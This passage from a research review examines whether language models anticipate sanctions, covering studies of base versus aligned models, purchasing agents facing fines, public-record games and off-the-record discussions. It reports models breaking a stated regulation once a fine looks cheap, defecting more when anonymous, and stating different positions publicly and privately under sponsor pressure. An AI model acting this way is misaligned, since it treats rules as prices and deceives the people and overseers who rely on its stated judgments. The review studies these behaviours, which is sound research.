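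More importantly for sanctions, correlation only measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices. A model that overestimated the chance of rejection by 20 percentage points every time would have the same correlation as one without that error. NormReact's main finding is an error of this kind, because the models predict punishment too often overall. A base model could have the higher correlation in every comparison in these games and still predict far too much punishment.

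### A larger collection of experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a score that does penalise such errors. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, in a dataset called Psych-201. For each response in their test set, they scored a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that response. A model that gave the response a 90% chance scores 0.11, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30, so lower is better.

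Aligned models did worse than their base versions in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. All three are below 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small effect.

The gap may be growing, though. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period.

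Aligned models tend to be more certain of their answers, which lowers their score whenever someone makes an unusual choice. This can't fully explain their lower scores, because a model that was only too certain would still pick people's actual choices as often as its base version, and the aligned models picked them less often.

Binz and colleagues found that aligned models did worse in every domain, which seems to conflict with the aligned models' success on lotteries. Different inputs may explain the discrepancy. Their transcripts contain everything a participant did earlier in the session, so a model can pick up that person's habits. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery alone and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose each option. Aligned models may be good at predicting what a typical person would do, but worse at tracking how a particular person behaves over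 time.

Further training doesn't have to make a base model worse at predicting people. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't seen. So the decline seems to come from what developers currently train models to do.

Psych-201 includes moral dilemmas and a public goods game from research on how punishment affects welfare. But Binz and colleagues group their results by broad domain and don't report how well the models predict punishment.

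### Teaching models to talk about reputation

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, changed the training of language models and then checked whether the models mentioned reputation. For each of three small models (Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Pixtral 12B), they fine-tuned one version on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101 and another on cynical opposites of those rules, written by GPT-5 mini.

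The models then faced 100 dilemmas in which an AI system discovers something, such as a user's hidden addiction or a job that went to an unqualified favourite. Each model had to decide whether to conceal or reveal the information, and give a reason. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had written each one.

Before the extra training, about 40% of Llama's reasons appealed to rules or professional boundaries, and another 40% to moral principles. In the norm-breaking version, 85% of its reasons appealed to self-interest. The figure for Pixtral was about 65%, although many of its answers made no sense. Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons. "Protect reputation" was the most common norm-breaking phrase in all three models.

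Nguyen and colleagues put concern about reputation into the training data, so their results don't establish that breaking norms makes a model think about its reputation. They instructed GPT-5 mini to assume that Reddit users are judgmental or hostile, and to justify behaviour as "strategic self-protection or reputation management". The word "reputation" appears 1,303 times in the resulting 2,894 training examples and almost never in the norm-following ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the norms from that of GPT-5 mini's style.

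The reasons are also weak evidence about what the models expected. The prompt asked for the action first and the reason second, so a model had already chosen an action before it mentioned reputation. The reputation was also often someone else's, as when the norm-breaking Llama hid an employee's cryptocurrency mining to protect the employee's reputation.

Still, the experiment shows that fewer than 3,000 short examples can make a model write as if people were waiting to attack. This makes it more plausible that alignment training could add an expectation of punishment if the data contained one. Nobody has shown that ordinary alignment data does, and this experiment can't show it because the models had all gone through alignment training before it began. The change was also easy to undo. Given a standing instruction to value truth above everything else, the norm-breaking Llama gave only moral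 reasons.

### Where other tendencies come from

Research on other tendencies shows that alignment training can produce behavior that base models hardly display. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models almost never let irrelevant cues, such as an answer suggested by the user, change their answers. Alignment training strengthened a faint internal pattern in these models by a factor of three to five.

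However, a difference between a base model and its aligned version doesn't prove that the alignment data caused it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases in the models OLMo and T5. One was belief bias, in which prior beliefs distort judgments about whether an argument is valid. On one test of belief bias, scored from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

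To test whether the two sets of fine-tuning data had taught the models opposite biases, the researchers fine-tuned each model on each set, using three random seeds. Across all the biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Pretraining had apparently created tendencies that appeared only once the models learned to answer questions. Expectations about punishment could arise the same way.

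Alignment training seems to have little effect on how models recognize norms. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares how strongly different attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, respond to moral content. The pattern was much the same before and after instruction training, which suggests that models learn to distinguish moral content from other content mainly during pretraining. The study doesn't cover predictions about what other people will do.

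"Alignment training" also covers several procedures, which can have different effects. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that a model acquires most of its values when developers fine-tune it on example answers, and that preference training with widely used datasets barely changes them. If expectations about sanctions behave like values, the formula for preference training describes the less important stage. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares two models that different developers trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta's version sometimes acted against its own stated moral judgment, while the version from the research institute Ai2 showed no such gap.

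### Why these results don't carry over to sanctions

None of the studies that compare base and aligned models measures how well they predict enforcement. The strategic games come closest, because rejecting a stingy offer punishes the person who made it. But only victims react in those games, whereas NormReact also includes questions about onlookers with no stake. In the Dutch diaries, onlookers were much less likely than victims to act on an urge to punish.

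A NormReact scenario is also more like the first round of a game than the tenth, because it describes one violation and usually includes little about earlier interactions between the violator and the observers. Aligned models predicted people better than base models did in first rounds. If the same is true of NormReact, base models would do worse on it than the aligned models did, and alignment training would be improving predictions of sanctions.

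The direction of the models' errors is another problem for the idea that alignment training shifts predictions towards what people endorse. NormReact's raters mostly favoured restraint after a violation, so a model shifted towards their view would predict too little gossip and confrontation. The six models in the study predicted too much of both.

One reply is that raters in preference training judge an assistant's advice, and "talk to Tom about it" may sound more helpful than "leave it alone". When asked what observers should do, the models did favour verbal confrontation. Training that rewards such advice could explain why they also predict too much confrontation. It can't explain their predictions of gossip, which the same training should make less likely.

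Some evidence suggests that aligned models judge enforcers' motives more favorably than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models and people judge why a doctor reported a colleague for fraud. Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models all judged the doctor to be more concerned for others, and less motivated by a wish to harm the colleague, than people did. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's own explanations mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. A model that judges enforcement to be public-spirited might recommend it more readily. But these judgments are about motives rather than expectations about enforcement, and Wu and Shi's results for aligned models can't show whether alignment training produced them.

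The other reply is that base models may predict even more sanctions than aligned models do. Suppose people expect 40% of strangers to impose a sanction, an aligned model predicts 65%, and its base version predicts 85%. Alignment training would then have lowered the model's prediction, but not enough to match people's expectations. NormReact measured only the error of aligned models, which isn't enough to determine whether training raised or lowered their predictions.

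### Three suspected causes

Rai and colleagues conjecture that there are three causes: outrage in the training text, a reward for decisive moral answers, and safety policies that push models towards open condemnation.

Outrage in the training text is the best explanation for the excess gossip, since neither raters nor written principles are likely to favour talking behind somebody's back. A model might also have learned how Reddit commenters reacted to a particular story and predict the same reaction from a coworker. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may have seen Social Chemistry 101, the source of NormReact's scenarios, during pretraining, and they describe the norms of the Reddit users behind it as often confrontational. Researchers could test for this memorisation with new scenarios written after the models' training data ends.

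Training that rewards decisive answers would make models less likely to choose "do nothing", because that answer can look like a refusal to answer the question. But this should affect predictions about good deeds as well as bad ones. We could test this by asking models how coworkers would respond when someone brings in a cake or stays late to help. If a model predicts much more praise than people do, it overestimates reactions in general, and calling it punitive would be misleading. NormReact contains only violations, so it can't show whether a model overestimates all reactions or only punishment. Most of the models did choose "do nothing" more often when the observer was a stranger, so they don't avoid that answer altogether.

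The explanation that safety training teaches models to condemn norm violations has the least support, at least for the commercial models. Such training should make a model rate acts as more wrong than people do. None of the three commercial models did this, although their developers put considerable effort into safety training. The three open models did, so the explanation might hold for them, but their harsher ratings could also have come from the pretraining text.

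### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give NormReact to base models and their aligned versions. A base model might continue the survey's list of questions instead of answering them, so researchers would have to adapt the survey. They could use Shapira and colleagues' method to read the probability that each model gives to each of the eight possible reactions, and then compare, for example, a model's probability for gossip with the share of raters who chose it.

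If an aligned model puts 65% of its probability on sanctions from strangers, compared with about 40% for people, the most likely explanation for the gap would depend on the base model's figure.

| Base model's figure | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 65% | The harshness comes from pretraining and survives alignment training |
| 40% | The harshness only appears with alignment training |
| 85% | Pretraining produces even more harshness, and alignment training reduces it |

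The first result could be an accident. Five of the eight reactions count as sanctions, so a base model that didn't understand the survey and spread its probability evenly would put 62.5% on sanctions. It would seem to expect too many sanctions from strangers and too few from close friends and family, from whom people expect a reaction 78% of the time. Before drawing any conclusion, researchers should shuffle the order of the options and check that a base model's answers change sensibly with social distance and with how serious the violation is.

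A test of whether alignment training shifts predictions towards what people endorse would need both of NormReact's questions about behaviour, what observers would do and what they should do. If training has this effect, the aligned model's answers about what observers would do should be closer than the base model's to what human raters said observers should do. Raters expected gossip but disapproved of it, so the aligned model should predict less gossip than the base model does.

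*Principled Under Pressure* measured the gap between an aligned model's judgment and action before any pressure was applied, and got 0.055 in the chat format but −0.038 in plain text. A comparison that used only one format could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Models with and without alignment training should each answer in both formats, as they did in the strategic games.

The 450 scenarios should be enough to measure the difference between the two models in a pair. If that difference varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. But one pair shows only the effect of one developer's training recipe. A general answer requires many pairs, preferably including several recipes applied to the same base model.

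If the aligned versions turned out harsher, the next step would be to swap their training data, as Itzhak and colleagues did, to see whether the harshness comes from the data or the base model. Testing each model after fine-tuning on examples and again after preference training would show which stage produced the harshness. Olmo would suit this work well because it is fully open and reproducible.

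No one appears to have published such a comparison. Rai and colleagues do not establish where the bias comes from, and *SCENE* (2026), a newer test of how models recognise norms and respond to sanctions in group chats, also covers only aligned models. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run on open models, and the pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested already include the Llama and Gemma families. To run it on GPT, Claude and Gemini, outside researchers would need base versions that the developers haven't released.

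## Do models act differently when punishment or loss of reputation is in prospect?

Language models often behave differently when researchers mention a penalty or an audience. The change isn't always for the better, since several models break a rule more often once they learn the fine is small. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model what the sanction would be. A model can use that information well and still be unable to foresee a sanction nobody has mentioned.

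### Deterrence, and fines that work as prices

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence its standard form in 1968. On his account, a rational person breaks a rule if

gain > p × F

where p is the probability of punishment and F is its size, in the same units as the gain. The right-hand side is a simpler version of the expected social cost in Tom's case. If credit for Anita's analysis is worth 40 points to Tom, predictor A's total of 75 points should stop him, and predictor B's total of 15 should not.

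For someone indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of losing 100 points deters as much as a 50% chance of losing 20. The formula doesn't include the rule's wording or who issued it. It also implies that adding a penalty can't increase violations if nothing else changes.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an apparent exception in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When daycare centres introduced a fine for picking children up late, late pickups increased. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of permission to do something that had previously been prohibited.

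In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how well deterrence describes language models compared with two other theories. According to legitimacy theory, people obey a rule because they accept the authority behind it, whatever the penalty. According to expressive theories of law, a rule works by signalling what other people do and approve of.

### Twelve purchasing agents

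Each of twelve models played Penny, a purchasing assistant on a company's chat system with instructions to find good value. A colleague asks which of five suppliers to use for toner. The cheapest charges $2,800, delivers in two days and has good reviews, but it lacks an ISO 14001 certificate, and a state environmental regulation concerns suppliers without one. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200, so ignoring the regulation saves $2,400. The certified supplier also takes a week to deliver and has only decent reviews.

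The researchers worded the regulation as a command, a notice or an option. The command said the state "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The notice said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, and the optional version added that following it wasn't mandatory.

They also varied the fine. Penny saw its size and a phrase describing how likely an audit was to flag the purchase. The probabilities below are the researchers' rough translations of those phrases.

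| Fine | Stated chance | Assumed probability | Expected fine | Saving minus expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 | $1,920 |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | 50% | $2,400 | $0 |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 80% | $5,760 | −$3,360 |

At the medium fine, the expected penalty only cancels the saving from using the uncertified supplier, which is still faster and better reviewed. A model that applied Becker's formula to these figures would choose a certified supplier only when the fine was large.

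Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination 25 times per model. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of purchases from uncertified suppliers was as follows.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 2% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| Notice | 30% | 55% | 16% | 8% |
| Optional | 85% | 66% | 44% | 27% |

When the prompt contained no regulation, the models almost never chose a certified supplier. The command alone made them do so nearly every time, which is hard to attribute to a penalty, since none was mentioned. Adding a small fine then increased uncertified purchases under both the command and the notice, much as the daycare fine increased lateness. The same fine reduced uncertified purchases under the optional wording. This pattern fits the idea that a fine acts as a price, because a price can weaken an obligation only if one already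 exists.

Deterrence can also explain the pattern. Somebody who hears only that the state requires certified suppliers doesn't know the penalty, and might imagine a heavy fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract. Learning that the fine is $2,400 and unlikely would lower their estimate, and on Becker's account they should then break the rule more readily. Researchers could easily check this by asking the models in the no-fine condition what penalty they expect. If the answer is far above $480, deterrence could explain the results without a separate effect of prices on obligations.

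Okamoto and colleagues also tried other names for the fine, which might have distinguished between the explanations. At the medium level, Gemini 3 Flash chose certified suppliers 64% of the time when the sanction was called a "fine" and only 28% when it was called a "charge". But the figure was 60% for "surcharge", which is as commercial a word as "charge", and 48% for the less commercial "penalty". With 25 trials behind each percentage, the results are too erratic to show which explanation is right.

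### Which theory fits which model?

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The table gives the share of uncertified purchases for each model. The column for all trials includes the experiments with managers, deadlines and other pressures described below.

| Model | All trials | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Notice, no fine | Notice, small fine | Notice, large fine |
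|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 36% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 27% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 32% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 0% | 7% | 7% | 60% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 32% | 4% | 16% | 28% | 20% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 0% | 12% | 29% | 80% | 4% |
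| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 0% | 66% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55% | 0% | 52% | 68% | 100% | 8% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 71% | 17% | 38% | 81% | 81% | 54% |

Okamoto and colleagues found that, under the command, five models never chose an uncertified supplier when the fine was small, and only Gemini, Gemma and GLM became much less compliant. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that stating a penalty substantially reduced compliance in all twelve models.

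The command is also the fairest test, because the other wordings leave it unclear what counts as a violation. The notice without a fine does not include what the regulation requires, and the optional version allows any supplier, yet the researchers count every uncertified purchase as non-compliance. Some of the reported variation between models therefore comes from differences in how they interpret vague or permissive instructions.

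The researchers say that legitimacy theory best describes GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama, which mostly followed the regulation regardless of its wording. But GPT-OSS and Qwen never chose a certified supplier when the regulation was optional and carried no fine, and always chose one when the fine was medium or large. These two models seem to obey mandatory rules but weigh the costs when compliance is optional.

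Gemini's behavior fits deterrence best. Even under a direct command, it chose uncertified suppliers 66% of the time with a small fine, 14% with a medium one and never with a large one. Grok was just as sensitive to fines when it had only the notice, but it never broke the command, whatever the fine. The researchers place GLM at the extreme of the cost-benefit group, but its behavior doesn't fit deterrence well, because it still chose uncertified suppliers 54% of the time when the expected fine was more than twice the saving.

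They conclude that the theories describe ways of behaving that each model shows to some degree, and this seems right. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of training predicted which behaviour a model would show.

### Bosses, deadlines and other offices

In further experiments, Penny received one more piece of information along with the regulation. The table shows the twelve models' average results under the notice with a small fine.

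| What else Penny learned | Uncertified purchases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| Local groups are criticising companies that use uncertified suppliers | 18% |
| Another office paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order | 21% |
| The local business press has named some of these companies | 27% |
| Another office used a certified supplier and passed an audit | 29% |
| Competitors have started requiring certified suppliers | 36% |
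| Another office used an uncertified supplier, had no audit and saved money | 70% |
| The purchasing director authorises any supplier | 75% |
| The board has made cost the top priority | 95% |
| The colleague needs the toner quickly | 99% |

Telling models about a threat to the company's reputation was about as effective at keeping them to certified suppliers as telling them about an actual fine. However, the messages about reputation also contain hints about what Penny's superiors want. In the message about local groups, the company's leadership has raised the subject at a staff meeting, and in the one about the press, the publicity department has asked everyone to be thoughtful.

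Okamoto and colleagues almost certainly compared the regulation alone with the regulation plus community pressure, although they present these results as showing that community pressure works better than government regulation. Their instructions for assembling the prompts place each message alongside the regulation, and the results vary with the size of the fine, which is part of the regulation's text. However, one of their captions describes the messages as replacing the regulation.

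The messages about another office also mix two influences. An office that used a certified supplier and "passed clean" sets a good example and is evidence that audits happen. An office that saved money without an audit sets a bad example and suggests that audits are rare. A model could respond to either message by copying its peers or by revising its estimate of how likely punishment is.

Orders from above influenced the models more than anything they learned about other offices. The board's policy contains Becker's rule, which says that fines shouldn't override cost savings when the expected fine is lower than the extra cost of complying. When the fine is large, the expected fine exceeds that cost, so the policy gives no reason to choose an uncertified supplier. The models still chose one about 71% of the time. They apparently took "minimise costs" from the policy and ignored the condition.

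The deadline had the largest effect, but the colleague also writes that seven or eight days is "too long for this one", which rules out both certified suppliers. Penny then has to break the rule or tell the colleague that no supplier is suitable. This tests whether a model will disappoint a user and has little to do with the prospect of a fine.

The models did at least take the rule into account. In 96% of 6,743 uncertified purchases, the reply mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine, sometimes adding that the company would still save money after paying the fine. But Penny loses nothing when the company is fined or gets bad press. Penny is told to keep costs down, so counting a fine as a cost is part of the job. A model that does the job well will respond to fines whether or not it has anything like the worry that might stop Tom.

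### A public record in a one-round game

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) made the consequences fall, at least nominally, on the model's own reputation. They tested five small open models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

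Each game lasted one round. In half of the 1,000 trials, the researchers told the model that its choice would go on a public record visible to future partners, and that cooperating would raise its reputation score by one point while defecting would lower it by one. In the other half, they told the model that its choice was anonymous. They measured image concern as the difference in cooperation between the two conditions.

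Cooperation was 11.6 percentage points higher in public for the three reasoning models and 3.9 points higher for the two ordinary ones. If the models in each group split the 1,000 trials, as the description suggests, these differences have a sampling error of roughly 3 points. In that case, the effect in the reasoning models is probably real, but the effect in the ordinary models could be chance. Cross and colleagues' GPT-4o agents also behaved differently when observed, punishing more often when a future partner would find out.

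The same models responded far more to the other player's reputation than to their own. They received a score from −5 to 5 for each partner, along with the partner's recent choices. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners at the top of the scale than with those at the bottom, and the ordinary models 37 percentage points more often.

These models didn't have to predict any loss of reputation, because the researchers had told them what each choice would do to their score. The announcement that cooperation earns "+1" might also work as a hint about the right answer. A useful variation would make the choice public without saying how anyone will judge it. Another would announce that cooperating lowers the score, which would show whether models are protecting their reputation or just cooperating more when somebody is watching.

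It's also unclear why a model would protect its score. No future partner ever appears, so a model that maximised only points would ignore the record. The models may have treated the future partners as real, or recognised a famous experiment in which people behave better when others can see them.

### When other people's cooperation is a temptation

In the anonymous condition, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of 5 than against partners with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so can't hurt their own reputation.

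Given the payoffs, this strategy makes sense for anyone interested only in points. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q more. The advantage of defecting grows from 1 point against a partner who never cooperates to 2 against one who always does, so it is larger in a community that believes more strongly in cooperation.

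The temptation can even determine the choice. Suppose a snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers, and each gets a benefit b of 3 if it is cleared. Digging has a total cost c of 1.5, which the drivers split if they both dig. One of them, Maya, thinks there's an 80% chance that the other will dig, because 80% of people in the area do.

| | The other driver digs | The other driver stays in the car | Average for Maya |
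|---|---|---|---|
| Maya digs | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.1 |
| Maya stays in the car | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |

Staying in the car yields 0.3 more. If Maya had thought that only half of the people in the area dig, digging would have yielded more (1.875 against 1.5), because the road might otherwise stay blocked. The two choices yield the same when she expects two thirds of people to dig. If she expects more than that to dig, she has a reason to stay in the car and let them do it.

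A norm-utility model adds the social cost of breaking a norm to these payoffs. In a simple version,

utility = material payoff − w × n

where n is the share of the community who would hold the violation against the person, and w is how much that matters to them. The second term is zero for someone who follows the norm. If the 80% who dig would also disapprove of Maya for staying in the car, her utility from doing so is 2.4 − 0.8w. She should dig if w is above 0.375.

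In this example, 80% is both the share of people who dig, which tempts Maya to stay in the car, and the share who would think less of her for staying there, which discourages her. These are Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations, and they can differ. If 80% of people dig but only 10% mind when somebody else doesn't, Maya gets out only if w exceeds 3.

An experimenter who tells models only that most people cooperate can expect one model to cooperate more and another less, depending on the game and on the weight, w, that each gives to disapproval. A prompt that also asks the model to value conformity sets w. If the model then cooperates, it is following that instruction, and we learn little about how much weight it would have given to disapproval without it.

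### On and off the record

The studies above state the fine or the reputation points explicitly. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) instead left the model to infer the negative consequences of speaking up. Two agents running on the same model discuss a decision for five rounds, such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. One agent has its own reason to disagree with the other.

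In some versions of the story, the researchers gave this agent something to gain by agreeing or something to lose by disagreeing. For example, it might owe something to a sponsor or depend on the other party for future funding. They didn't tell it to agree, persuade anyone or protect its career. In each round, the agent stated its position once in public and once off the record, with an assurance that the other agent would never see the private answer. The private answers did not appear in the later conversation.

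Across ten models and 750 discussions, the agent's public and private positions differed 2.8% of the time when the story included no extra pressure and 39.9% of the time when it included pressure to agree. When the story instead included background that supported the agent's own position, they differed 0.5% of the time, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

| Model | Positions differed, pressure from the past | Positions differed, pressure from the future |
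|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 85% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 9% |

This is the best evidence here that models can respond to a social penalty that nobody has stated as a number or a rule. Some agents named the penalty in private. One that had publicly supported a promotion said off the record that it wanted to honour its sponsor's influence and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

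Expected punishment may not be the main reason, though. If it were, we might expect future dependence on the other agent to matter most, but on average positions differed 46% of the time when the pressure came from past events and 34% when it came from the future. The agents may have been acting out gratitude or loyalty more than calculating the consequences of disagreeing. These motives are hard to separate, since someone who lets down a past sponsor can also expect consequences.

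The private channel may also create some of the difference. When characters in stories speak off the record, it is usually to contradict what they said in public. The private answers show that what a model says depends on who will read it, but Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that these answers don't reveal what the model really believes.

In these stories, social pressure also worked against honest judgment. An agent on a promotion committee should give its own assessment of the evidence, but several models gave a different one when honesty risked offending a sponsor. A model sensitive to social costs will do whatever the people around it reward, including staying silent about Tom.

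Being watched by someone with no stated power to reward or punish has much smaller effects. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. They told some groups that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, some that an automated AI auditor was, and others that nobody was. Between the first round and the last, the variety of words the models used rose by 24.9% with the researchers, 22.2% with the auditor and 20.6% with no monitoring.

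The researchers take this as evidence that models respond more strongly to human observers than to AI ones. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between human and AI observers was not significant, and neither was the difference between monitoring and no monitoring. The only significant difference was between monitoring by university researchers and a condition with a passive academic audience, where variety rose by 17.7%. Messages to the passive audience were about 3% longer than the rest. The debaters made much the same arguments in every condition, so even a reliable effect would be one of style.

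### Following a norm without any threat

Models also copy what others do when there is no prospect of a penalty, which makes it harder to attribute good behaviour to expected sanctions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) divided agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. In one experiment, Chen replaced these rounds with invented histories, then let each agent divide 10 points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. The table shows the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group.

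| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, though nobody had threatened to punish them for doing otherwise. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. The same tendency could explain why Okamoto and colleagues' models were more likely to use certified suppliers after another office had done so, even though their estimate of the chance of a fine did not change.

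Other group members' judgments did affect one choice. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, the agent could give up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96% to 100% of agents did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the figure fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. It also fell on GPT-4.1, but only to 67%, when the group condemned the cheat.

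The agents may have been imitating the way people distance themselves from a disgraced colleague to protect their own reputations. They could also have been punishing the cheat, and stopping when the group had done it for them or signalled that it wasn't necessary. Not all recent models have this habit. Only 12% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's agents paid, and none of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

Anyone who breaks a norm among such agents suffers a severe and lasting loss of reputation. In another experiment, two members of the agent's own group excluded and exploited it for five rounds. Fifteen rounds later, the stronger models still gave the offenders about 0 of 10 points, even if the offenders had apologised or returned what they took. A public reprimand by the rest of the group did more than an apology or repayment to restore the agent's generosity towards the group, but it didn't increase what the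 offenders received. An agent that could foresee these reactions would have good reason to follow the norm, but Chen didn't test whether the prospect of them deters violations.

### Comparing what models do with what they expect

None of these experiments measured a model's expectations and its conduct separately, so they can't show whether expected sanctions change its behavior. Combining results from different studies doesn't settle the question either, although some of the models are related. The GPT-OSS, Llama and Gemma models in NormReact all predicted too much anger and punishment. Larger or newer members of the same families chose uncertified suppliers in 11%, 28% and 55% of Okamoto and colleagues' trials. That range is wider than we would expect if a general expectation of punishment made models careful, but the two studies used different versions, and a fine from the state is unlike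 gossip among coworkers.

Researchers could test this directly by having a model prepare Tom's slides from Anita's analysis, with Tom asking it to keep them short. The prompt would list who will be in the room but not describe how they might react. In one version, Anita and her four teammates attend. In another, the audience is only people who have never heard of her. In a third, the audience is a client, and nobody would complain in front of the client. The researchers would record how often the model leaves out Anita's name.

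In a separate conversation, the same model would estimate how likely each person in the room is to react to the missing credit, how they would react, and how much the reaction would hurt Tom. The formula for expected social cost combines these estimates into one number for each version. No one tells the model what the sanctions would be, so if it credits Anita more often in the versions where its own forecast is higher, that is evidence that the sanctions it expects affect its conduct.

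The researchers should then change the forecast, for example by adding that people in this office never object to shared slides. If the model's estimates fall and it starts leaving Anita out, the link between its forecast and its behavior is much more convincing. The added sentence could also change the norm itself, so the researchers would have to check that the model still rates leaving her out as wrong. A model that names Anita in every version may be following the norm regardless of sanctions, which many people would prefer.

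## Must a system expect sanctions in order to follow norms?

A system can follow norms without expecting any sanctions. People often do, even when complying costs them money and nobody will know. Researchers disagree about what sanctions are for, and therefore about what a system needs in their place. Some think sanctions work because people want to avoid them. Others treat them as information about how people behave in a given situation. Still others think people largely comply for the norm's own sake, whether or not anyone will punish them. These views lead to different predictions about how an aligned model will behave when nobody can object.

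### Sanctions as incentives

Becker's theory of deterrence is an example of the incentive account. Such theories typically assume that people list their options, work out the consequences of each, and pick the one with the highest expected value. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach and argues against it.

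If an aligned model works like this, it behaves well only as long as it expects sanctions for behaving badly. Suppose that leaving Anita out is worth 40 points to Tom. If there's an 80% chance that somebody will notice and react, any sanction above 50 points deters him. If the chance is 1%, the sanction has to exceed 4,000 points. Gossip and cold looks can't become 80 times as unpleasant to make up for the lower chance of a reaction.

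Incentives can also work without expectations, though. Leibo and colleagues describe habit-based theories, in which people rely on stored estimates of how well an action turned out in the past, without looking ahead. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that, in human history, approval and disapproval passed norms on by acting as reinforcement and punishment. If parents scold a child often enough for grabbing toys, the child may stop grabbing them even when no adult is in the room.

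Alignment training looks more like this than like Becker's calculation, since the trained model can keep giving the kinds of answers that raters preferred without predicting any penalty. Incentives could therefore have produced a model's good conduct even if the model now expects no reward or penalty. The main risk would then be that the habit fails in situations unlike those in training, whether or not anybody is watching.

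### Sanctions as information

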